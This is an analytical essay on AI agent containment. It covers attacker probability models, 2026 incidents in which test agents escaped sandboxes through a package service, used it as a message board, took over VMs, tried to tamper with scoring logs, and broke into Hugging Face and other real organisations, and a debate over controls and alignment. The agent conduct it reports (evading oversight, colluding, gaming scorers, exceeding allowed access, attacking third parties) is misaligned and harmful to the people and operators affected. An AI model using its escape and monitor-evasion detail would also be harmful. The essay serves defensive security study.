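If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 100 attempts, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 95 per cent after 3,000. A team making one attempt a day would need almost three years to reach 1,000, while a hundred agents working at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace would need less than a week.

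How much a second barrier of the same strength helps depends on whether the attacker must beat both in the same attempt. If so, the probabilities of success multiply to one in a million. If the attacker can beat the first, keep that progress and then work on the second, the expected work only doubles. In the table, each attempt costs $168, the median cost of a Zero Energy run.

| Arrangement | Expected attempts | Chance of success within 1,000 attempts | Expected cost |
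|---|---|---|---|
| One barrier | 1,000 | 63% | $168,000 |
| Two barriers, one after the other | 2,000 | 26% | $336,000 |
| Two barriers in the same attempt | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $168 million |

If an attacker has probability *p* of passing each of *k* barriers on a given try, the expected number of attempts is *k*/*p* if the attacker keeps all progress after a failure and 1/*p*ᵏ if the attacker keeps none. Many real arrangements are closer to *k*/*p*, although defence in depth is often drawn as a row of walls, which suggests 1/*p*ᵏ.

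An operator can try to undo an intruder's progress by destroying the sandbox each time the intruder has made ten attempts at the next barrier. If every break-in is a matter of luck, this raises the expected total from 2,000 attempts to about 101,000, because the intruder has to break in again each time. But a software flaw that worked today will work tomorrow, so an attacker who has found one can re-enter at will, and the expected total falls back to little more than 2,000. To stop the attacker from reusing the flaw, the operator has to notice the break-in, work out which flaw allowed it and fix it.

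Two-person approval is one of the few common controls where the attacker's chances of getting past each check multiply. Both people have to approve the same request to export model weights, and a mistaken approval last week doesn't count towards today's request. The probabilities multiply only if the second person checks the request independently.

### Three corrections to the model

Attempts by copies of one model are not independent, because the copies share blind spots. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a barrier has no flaw the model can find, and otherwise each attempt has a 0.2 per cent chance of success. The average is still 0.1 per cent per attempt, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 43 per cent, rather than the 63 per cent for independent attempts, and more attempts can never raise it above 50. The Zero Energy results resemble this pattern, since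 one model always failed and two always succeeded. A barrier that has withstood thousands of attempts by this year's models may therefore fail immediately against next year's. If agents learn from their failures, repeated attempts are instead more likely to succeed than independence would imply, because later attempts are better than the first.

If a boundary has no reachable flaw, *p* is zero and repeated attempts don't help the attacker. A missing network connection or a credential that doesn't grant access to a folder can come close to that, provided the software enforcing it is sound. Testing alone can't prove that *p* is zero. If a boundary survives 1,000 independent tests, the operator can be 95 per cent confident only that *p* is below about 0.3 per cent. At 0.3 per cent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

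Each attempt can also raise an alarm. Suppose an attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding and, if it fails, about a 1 per cent chance of triggering an alarm that ends the attack. The attacker then gets in before the alarm about 9 per cent of the time, however many attempts it can make. If the chance of an alarm is 10 per cent, that figure falls to about 1 per cent. A mediocre alarm can therefore contribute more than a second wall, as long as it ends the attack. If a person takes an hour to respond to the alarm and the agents make 1,000 attempts in that hour, at least one succeeds in 63 per cent of cases.

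### Defences that get weaker, and defences that don't

Vijay Bolina, a security chief who signed the Clock's call to action, writes that the entire defence model is "built on imposing cost on attackers" and that AI is about to make that cost zero. This is nearly true of defences that rely on tedium. If an administrator's key sits in one of 100,000 old log files, a person who spends a minute on each needs 1,667 hours to read them all. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens per file needs 100 million tokens. That is the budget of a single run on AISI's ranges, and a run cost between $1.19 and $85 depending on the model.

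Obscurity also becomes a weaker defence. An undocumented internal service or unusual software used to deter intruders who didn't want to spend a week learning how it worked. Many organisations also leave minor flaws unpatched because combining several of them into an attack would take too long. Small companies have often been safe because attacking them wasn't worth anyone's time.

Controls that make an action impossible, such as a credential that opens only one folder, don't rely on the attacker giving up. A limit on total outbound bandwidth also remains useful, because running more copies of an agent doesn't get the model weights out any faster.

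Limits on the number of attempts become more valuable as each attempt takes less effort. If a system allows ten attempts a day, an attacker needs 100 days to make 1,000, and the security team has that long to notice. These limits are hardest to enforce on a public hosting platform, where an attacker who has used up one account's attempts can open another. The platform has to count attempts across accounts, which means recognising when apparently unrelated accounts are part of the same attack.

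## How the controls performed in the incidents of 2026

The UK's simulated networks contained no one who could be harmed or respond to an attack. During 2026, agents under test also reached the real internet, and several attacked uninvolved organisations without being told to. The most serious case began in a test environment at OpenAI and ended inside Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies published accounts of it, so it is the best public evidence of how isolation, least privilege and egress control perform against agents that spend days trying to get past them.

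### OpenAI's test environment

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find software vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks. Because the filters that normally block such work would hide how capable the model is, OpenAI runs the test without them and relies on the test environment alone to contain the model.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container with a command line, Python and a way to install software. OpenAI controlled network access separately, with rules that varied by job. ExploitGym agents had no direct internet access. They could only install packages from OpenAI's internal, self-hosted instance of JFrog Artifactory, which fetched them from public registries and kept copies. Some other research jobs could also reach web pages through a central cache.

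OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" in its first disclosure, and the design closely resembled the deny-by-default rule in SP 800-53, with one approved exception. But agents could write to the package service as well as read from it, and many research jobs shared a credential for it.

### Warnings from May to July

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent that needed a different file deliberately left a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another in their sandboxes. The shared credential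 let them write to the service, so they didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the package service, partly using information on the board. At about the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and some disallowed internet access.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other machines. However, the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

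The agents kept their access until 4 July, when their traffic made the service unavailable. After another alert on 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken over the service. OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

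### The intrusion

The new restrictions held for about a day. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the package service again, using a different, previously unknown flaw. They were looking for the answers to ExploitGym and guessed that Hugging Face might store them.

| July 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Cyber tests resume | |
| 8–9 | Agents reach the internet, and two gain full control of the virtual machines beneath their sandboxes | First recorded actions, on 9 July |
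| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them with other agents | |
| 11–13 | | Agents break into production systems, until the security team cuts their network access |
| 16 | | The company discloses an intrusion by unknown agents |
| 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 | An alert reports unusual activity in the research environment | |
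| 20 | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and link the intrusion to OpenAI's own models | The company confirms that it had already replaced two of the credentials |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part | |

An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face, took full control of at least one production server and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials, some internal data, administrator-level access to one cluster of servers and a privileged foothold in another.

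Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events when it first disclosed the intrusion. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company's later technical report lists about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. That averages nearly three a minute, though most of them took place on a single day.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that its published software was clean. This is weak evidence that the defences prevented tampering, because the agents were looking for test answers and had little reason to alter anyone's model.

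The agents also used accounts on four other online services after finding the credentials publicly exposed. OpenAI found no sign of wider damage at those services.

### Blocked connections and the package service

On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked a direct attempt to connect to the internet by an agent that had taken over the virtual machine beneath its sandbox. The controls held after isolation had failed, which is how defence in depth is meant to work. The agent then got out through the package service, an indirect path that the controls permitted.

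Containment therefore depended heavily on the software of that one service, which had to keep agents away from public registries without carrying anything between sandboxes. When it failed, both egress control and the separation between agents failed. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes that used the message board between 7 and 13 July. A service shared by that many sandboxes offers about 1.4 million paths from one sandbox to another.

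In early July, OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found but still let the sandboxes reach a service that could reach the internet, and agents soon found another flaw in that service. There were more flaws. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a public list of such incidents, notes that JFrog credited OpenAI staff in a later release with finding eight vulnerabilities. Patching one flaw and resuming the test might have been reasonable if the next one had taken months of skilled work to find.

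After 20 July, OpenAI removed the package service from the environment, required every job there to run in a microVM, and initially blocked all outbound access. Its longer-term plan bars high-risk jobs from direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service when a task requires it. Two separate layers of network isolation, around the sandbox and around the whole cluster, would enforce this, and neither jobs nor compromised services should be able to change their own network boundaries.

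The cached service will need the same scrutiny as the package service. In May, agents in an unrelated job used OpenAI's web cache to write to Hugging Face with users' exposed credentials. OpenAI still plans to allow live fetching for other research jobs case by case.

### The shared credential

Many jobs shared one credential, so the package service treated an agent leaving messages for other agents as an authorised user taking an authorised action. In June, agents used the credential as a starting point for gaining administrator rights.

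Removing it from new jobs did not stop the messages. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave notes on the service. This new board was better organised, with ways to address messages, share files and settle conflicts between agents. Separate credentials would not have stopped this either if the service still stored one agent's input where others could read it.

Cleanup was also difficult. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. A day earlier, a different unreleased model had regained administrator access with signing material that previous agents had left in a readable part of the service. An operator that revokes stolen credentials therefore also has to replace any keys that can issue new ones.

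That model then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and may have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic. In another run the same day, agents took over a server by exploiting a publicly known flaw, which timely patching should have prevented. Neither episode contributed to the intrusion at Hugging Face, but together they show how far agents could get within OpenAI's research environment once they had administrator rights or found an unpatched machine.

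### Separation at Hugging Face

The isolation of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers failed. Uploaded datasets could make workers run code and reveal credentials for the production environment. OpenAI attributes the break-in partly to zero-days, but narrower credentials on the workers would still have limited the damage.

Least privilege worked only in some places. One GPT-5.6 agent had a credential that let it read information about a single server, and Hugging Face's cluster denied its requests for broader listings and stored secrets. Elsewhere, agents obtained credentials that let them spread into several internal clusters.

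The 14 user credentials involve a different failure. Their owners had exposed them, and they still gave write access to the platform. A hosting platform can't stop its users from exposing credentials, but it can search public files for them and revoke any it finds.

Modal, a cloud company, says the agents did not compromise its platform or the isolation between its customers. The agents used Modal's service as a launch point by taking over an application that a customer had left open to anyone. This was a weak test of the isolation, since agents that wanted a relay had what they needed inside that customer's container.

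Hugging Face closed the routes that had let datasets run code, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and tightened the rules on what can run on its clusters.

### Detection and response

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because a language model sorted its security alerts and connected several of them. The agents broke in on a Saturday, and the team cut them off on the Monday. This was far quicker than in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, where intruders typically went unnoticed for 14 days, but the agents still had access for most of a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

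Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists this way of reconstructing an attack among the response measures that worked, along with replacing credentials in bulk and replacing servers instead of repairing them.

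OpenAI had chances to respond before the break-in at Hugging Face. Its staff saw disallowed internet access about 46 days before it, received the scanning alert 14 days before, and discovered the takeover of the package service 6 days before. The failure on 27 June was the decision to let the test continue, because the monitoring tools had worked and the responders understood what the agents were doing. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the importance of the message board. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

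Alerts are hard to judge during a hacking test partly because the test produces traffic that looks like hacking. Once responders have traced an alert to the test, they can attribute almost any suspicious activity to it. They need to check whether the agent is acting outside the systems it has permission to attack, which they can do only if someone listed those systems beforehand.

Once OpenAI recognised the link on 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. Nolan (2026) reports that the company paused some of its AI training for two weeks.

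OpenAI now also uses automated monitors to examine models' written reasoning and actions in more of its research work, aiming to notify staff of a concern within 30 minutes. If responders to a severe alert can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. The company is also adding decoys that reveal intruders and developing tools that use its own models to continually attack its research environment and look for weaknesses.

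OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but the company was checking for an attack it had already studied. Greenblatt reports from the outside investigation that agents developed a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. This is another reason for caution, because a monitor is useful only if agents can't alter the records it reads.

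### One testing company and four AI developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. While preparing records for an outside review, the company discovered a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic later put the total at seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

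All seven runs took place in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network and were told that they had no internet access. But the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, so no model had to break out of its environment to reach the internet.

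In the case with the most serious impact, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, before the registry's security system removed it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

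The victims' defences were often poor too. Claude got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew much of that explanation. Mythos 5 had strong evidence that the internet was real. In repeated experiments, it usually kept attacking even when researchers made that evidence clearer, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. For an operator, the missing barrier matters more than what the model believed. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

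In August, Anthropic admitted to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It paused cyber tests of unreleased models and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. It moved high-risk internal tests into stronger sandboxes and installed a monitor that can block an action before it happens. A review of recent internal tests found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had exploited, though they compromised nothing outside.

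To run unreleased models with reduced safeguards, outside testers must now commit to verifying the network settings before every test, having the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirming that the task can be solved. They also have to state the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a description such as "you do not have internet access" is false and sets no rule if the connection turns out to be open.

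Anthropic tested its monitors on records of the three main incidents. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. OpenAI's plan has the same problem because it relies partly on reading models' reasoning. Network rules and connection records avoid this problem because they don't depend on that reasoning.

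Other developers had used the same testing company. On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident in its exercises. OpenAI's explanation, quoted by Willison, was that a misconfigured environment was again open to the internet and the fictional target again shared a name with a real website. In August, Meta disclosed a similar break-in by one of its models. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta blamed an error by its testing partner. Irregular linked Meta's case to the problem Anthropic had disclosed. It said that no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack had occurred and that no issues remained open, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*.

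Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. Google had known since July but, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Willison quotes, saw no need to disclose the break-ins publicly because the model did no harm and stopped each time it recognised a real company. The public record of these incidents therefore depends partly on what each developer considers worth reporting.

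The four developers in these cases relied on the same supplier, so the failures were not independent. None of the developers appears to have caught the open connection before a test began. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI planned to review its procedures for outside testing, focusing on the riskier tests.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3

In early August, the US research firm Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped a sandbox during a test of its cybersecurity skills. AISI had developed the sandbox software. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* reports that the model gained access to information beyond the test environment. The model did not attack a third party, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*.

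RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, attributes the case to a network misconfiguration, although the word "escaped" suggests a defeated barrier. The model still had to find and exploit the mistake, so the case differs somewhat from an open connection that nobody had noticed. It also shows that a tester can use sandbox software from a specialist government institute and still end up with an unsafe network.

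### The UK study of 122 runs

AISI's own case arose during a comparison of two simulated networks, in which its staff ran seven models a total of 122 times. Its *Incident Report* found that in 10 of these runs, the models took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test's scope and targeted real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Unauthorised actions |
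|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs out of 43 is about 21 per cent, but that is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. The runs also influenced each other, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. GitHub connected these sandboxes much as the package service had connected OpenAI's.

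In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code. A human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm in its investigation, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

Each agent ran in a virtual machine, and none tried to break out of it or attack AISI's systems, so the sandbox did not fail. No firewall failed either, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It used detailed network controls in all its other tests. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI described what its own models did with internet access.

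General security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then the activity had lasted up to three days, and nobody had been watching the agents' actions in real time. AISI is adding network controls and real-time monitoring to these tests, and staff will have to justify internet access each time.

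AISI will also check that tasks are solvable. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. OpenAI also blames impossible tasks, and Anthropic found that agents looked elsewhere when they couldn't reach their intended target. This check takes little effort and removes one reason to probe the boundary. It can't replace the boundary, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

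### Missing controls and defeated controls

The table separates cases where a control was missing or misconfigured from cases where a control was in place and still failed. Operators can fix the first kind with existing methods, so the second kind is stronger evidence that those methods fall short. The July incident includes both kinds, so the table lists its parts separately.

| Case | Missing or misconfigured | In place and defeated |
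|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, messages between sandboxes | Separation of agents, because they shared a writable service and a credential | None needed at first |
| OpenAI, access to the internet | An approved exception that led to a service with internet access | The package service's own protections, through previously unknown flaws |
| OpenAI, virtual machines beneath the sandboxes | | The boundary around the container |
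| OpenAI, takeover of internal servers on 19 July | Patching of a public flaw, and removal of leftover keys | |
| OpenAI, response to the June alert | A rule for stopping the test | |
| Hugging Face | Narrow credentials for workers and clusters | Isolation of dataset processing, partly through zero-days |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models at Irregular | Egress control, and a check of the network before the test | None |
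| Google's model at Irregular | Apparently the same | None known |
| Moonshot's model at Frontier Security | Correct network rules for the sandbox | None known |
| AISI | Egress control, which AISI had chosen to omit, and real-time monitoring | None |

Some of these placements are debatable. Hugging Face's processing workers belong in both columns, because no patch could have stopped the zero-day, but better isolation might have contained it. The package service is also debatable, because its flaws were new, but OpenAI had chosen to let untrusted agents use a service that could reach the internet.

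Most of the organisations appear only in the column for missing or misconfigured controls. This is good evidence that configuration mistakes are common, but it doesn't show that correct configuration would have been enough. A model with an open internet connection has no reason to attack its sandbox, so the cases at Irregular and AISI didn't test how strong the sandboxes were. OpenAI's agents did have a reason, and two of them independently took over the virtual machines beneath their containers.

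The intrusion at Hugging Face depended on mistakes as well as zero-days. If the package service had been a fixed, read-only collection with no route to the internet, the agents could not have used the flaws they exploited to get out. OpenAI could also have ended the test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, based on what its responders already knew.

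## The arguments over whether conventional controls are enough

People who trust conventional security and people who doubt it both cite the July intrusion. Those who trust it point out that a read-only package store, or a decision to stop the test in June, would have prevented the break-in. Those who doubt it reply that "apply the controls correctly" is an unrealistic condition when attackers find nearly every mistake. They often talk past each other because the claim that conventional controls are enough combines four premises:

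1. The standards name the right goals.
2. Organisations can apply the standards correctly and keep their systems that way.
3. Correctly applied controls hold against attackers who can make many cheap attempts.
4. Security teams detect and stop whatever gets through before it does serious harm.

The argument can hold even if some of its premises are only partly true. An operator whose barriers never failed would need no alarms, and an operator could tolerate some barrier failures if its alarms led to every intruder being stopped within seconds. Bad settings are harder to compensate for because they can disable a barrier and its alarm together.

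### The goals in the standards

Hardly anyone in this debate rejects isolation, least privilege or egress control as goals. OpenAI writes that the fundamentals remain "as vital as ever". In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), advisers to security chiefs harshly criticise OpenAI but still recommend short-lived credentials, hard egress controls and segmentation for AI agents. The standards fit accelerator networks and model weights poorly, but the problem is mostly where operators apply the goals and to what.

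A more serious complaint is that the list of goals is incomplete. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI was wrong to rely on a single assessment of the model's intent, made at the start of the test. A long task can create new risks as the agent acquires capabilities. Alabi thinks the operator should respond to each such change by reconsidering which tools the agent may use and whether the task should continue. Zero trust partly does this by checking requests afresh, but it normally checks only whether a single request is permissible, so an agent that has just found a way to message a thousand others can still pass.

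Nearly 700 security chiefs discussed the intrusion on 23 July at a meeting organised by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). They concluded that conventional controls are still necessary but not sufficient against a system that will try any available path to its goal. Gadi Evron, who led the resulting briefing and runs an AI security company, wants controls inside agents that monitor their actions and decisions. Operators can build these controls only into their own agents, so they would not restrain an agent run by a criminal.

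The established goals look right and nearly complete for defending against outsiders, but for a laboratory's own agents they leave out detecting when an authorised program starts pursuing something its operator never asked for.

### The case that OpenAI neglected the basics

Some of OpenAI's critics argue that ordinary security would have been enough. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that the sandboxed agents' access to a package proxy was "entirely unnecessary". In Keirstead's design, an agent requests software from people or other agents outside the sandbox, and they place it in a read-only location. Keirstead also said that high-security tests normally use a data diode, a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction.

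This is a strong criticism because the agents used the package service both to get out of their sandboxes and to reach each other. A read-only copy in each sandbox would have prevented both, however many flaws the service's software had. A diode is harder to apply here because, if it lets packages in and nothing out, the laboratory needs another channel for the test results, and somebody has to check what that channel carries.

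After the first break-in, OpenAI knew that its agents were exploiting the package service, but it didn't add enough monitoring to detect the next exploit. Jake Williams, an adviser whom IANS quotes, calls this "nothing short of negligence". Jessica Hebenstreit, another adviser, says many controls that could have prevented the incident were missing, and faults OpenAI for telling other defenders to learn from it without saying what they should do.

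Some of the early criticism was mistaken, though correcting it does little to excuse OpenAI. Monitoring tools had raised alerts in June and early July, but Keirstead, who spoke before OpenAI published its technical report, inferred that nobody had been monitoring the environment. The Stack concluded from the first disclosures that the sandboxes' design was not the problem, but two agents had taken over the virtual machines their sandboxes ran on.

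These critics accept that controls work when correctly applied, and say that OpenAI didn't apply them. But their evidence also casts doubt on the premise that organisations can apply them. OpenAI had the necessary expertise. On 1 July, Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of its technical staff, gave a public talk about sandboxes for agents. Bhardwaj warned that an overzealous model might try to take control of its machine, argued for microVMs over containers, and said security had to come before performance. By then, agents had controlled OpenAI's package service for about five days. The company did not make microVMs compulsory for every job in that environment until 20 July.

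OpenAI was not the only organisation to make such mistakes. Four developers used test exercises with an open internet connection, and a government institute gave its agents internet access based on an outdated risk assessment. If organisations this skilled keep getting the basics wrong, the critics need to explain why others would do better.

One explanation is that laboratories could have contained their agents but neglected to. They were in a hurry, and until July none had suffered much from an escape. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the intrusion. They propose making AI companies liable for what their agents do and setting standards for how the companies govern themselves. They also admit that they had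 been too confident that companies would take basic precautions without being required to.

Liability would give managers a reason to pay for dull maintenance work, so it should lead to fewer mistakes. It's unlikely to eliminate them, and OpenAI warns that agents may find and use a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfectly configured environment.

### Continuous automated testing

OpenAI's main proposal for keeping systems correctly configured is automated checking. It recommends that organisations continuously run their own attacking agents against their production systems. The agents would try to break "invariants", statements that should always be true, such as "no sandbox can reach the internet". According to OpenAI, gaps appear through human error, through several apparently unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks, and through edits by people who don't realise that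 a system matters for security.

The benefit of frequent testing is easy to estimate. If gaps open at a steady rate and each stays open until the next test, a gap lasts half the testing interval on average. Multiplying this duration by the rate gives the average number of gaps open at any moment. The table assumes that changes to the system open twelve gaps a year.

| Testing interval | Average life of a gap | Average number open |
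|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 6 |
| Three months | 6.5 weeks | 1.5 |
| One week | 3.5 days | 0.12 |
| One day | 12 hours | 0.02 |

A yearly test, which the wording of NIST's exfiltration control permits, would leave an attacker six gaps to choose from at a typical moment.

The figures assume that each test finds every gap and that staff fix them immediately. If the testing agent can't recognise one in six gaps, two a year stay open no matter how often it runs, and after three years there are six again. A leading laboratory has an advantage over most outside attackers because it can test with a newer model than they have. It has no such advantage over its own newest model, which it most needs to contain, but it can partly compensate by giving the testing agent more time, the source code and a plan of the network.

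There is good evidence that agents can find such gaps, since they did so all summer without being asked to. JFrog credited OpenAI staff with finding eight vulnerabilities in its package software. There is still no evidence that continuous testing keeps a large system secure. In August, OpenAI was making initial assessments through its existing security teams and had published no before-and-after figures. The method also requires an organisation to run a capable hacking agent permanently inside its own network, so that agent needs narrow permissions and a reliable boundary too.

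### How many layers, and how independent

OpenAI takes a middle position on whether correctly applied controls hold. It says that organisations should never assume any single control is fully robust, and should meet each security objective with several overlapping and independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation. It reasons that agents then have to get past all of them at once.

That last step is too optimistic, because when attackers can keep their progress, another layer adds to their work rather than multiplying it. In July, the agents took over a virtual machine, kept that access, and then worked on the outbound controls.

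Independence also means that one flaw or stolen key opens only one layer. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's cloud environment obtained credentials belonging to the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI had stored them in the same service as many other secrets, so a single break-in exposed both the systems and part of what was guarding them. OpenAI now advises defenders to expect attacks on the controls themselves and to add safeguards against such attacks.

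### Cotra's case for changing the models

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident with two other researchers. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports Cotra's view that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Cotra argues that a laboratory can harden its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable six months later and, if they still have the same motives, will try their hardest to find holes.

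Cotra has strong reasons for emphasising motives. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that investigators put the number of agents that joined the attack at 700. Most were looking for ways to undermine the automatic scorer, because they already had a way to get answers. Agents pressured each other to sacrifice their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and several volunteered. Many agents helped with work that did not benefit their own tasks.

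Cotra therefore denies that correctly applied controls will hold for long, and expects detection to get much harder once agents try to deceive people as well as scoring programs. Cotra forecasts that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. They might then weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer models. Cotra is extrapolating from one very unusual incident, and says that the agents in it weren't trying very hard to be sneaky.

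The "losing battle" argument is most convincing where a sandbox stays connected to useful services, since a better model can look for flaws in each service's software. It is less convincing where the operator has removed the connection altogether, because a data diode doesn't get weaker when models improve. But laboratories test agents in order to use them, so some output has to reach people or other programs, which a more capable agent may be better at misleading.

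Cotra wants AI companies, researchers and governments to develop a new science and minimum standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat. The standards would need to be "enforced uniformly and fairly". This remedy applies to a laboratory's own models. It does little about agents that outsiders control, because a criminal who aims an agent at a hosting platform wants it to break in. Hugging Face can't retrain the models that attack it, so it needs strong controls whatever the laboratories do.

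OpenAI's investigation supports the idea that a laboratory can change its models' behaviour. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. During training, models had also earned rewards for cheating and for probing their environment, which made both more common. Removing impossible tasks and faulty rewards should therefore help.

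Instructions seem to help too. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and standing instructions that its customers' models receive, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and calls some of them preliminary. If one agent in ten would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attackers among 1,200 agents from 120 to about one. A single attacker would have no others to share discoveries with, which would have mattered a great deal in July, but it could still succeed if it found an easy gap.

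CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue what their makers intend) as of security. Kapoor and Narayanan see it primarily as a security failure. They agree with Cotra that the problem of controlling agents is unsolved and that today's methods won't be enough as capabilities grow. But they expect companies to achieve more by spending additional money on control, through better research, usable tools and organisational changes, than by spending it on alignment.

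They also take comfort that the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. Cotra sees the same facts as a warning that may not come again, because later agents could hide better, and the record so far is consistent with both readings.

For now, controls are easier to verify than a model's motives. An engineer can check whether a sandbox reaches the internet by trying to connect from inside it, but has no comparably direct way to check that a model has no motive to cheat, especially if the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test. Better-behaved models would still help, since they would try to get past the controls less often.

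### Machine-checked proofs

Attacking a program can reveal flaws but can't show that none remain. A formal proof can show that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, and a separate program checks each step. More attempts don't help an attacker against a property that holds, so proofs support the premise that correct controls withstand cheap, persistent attackers.

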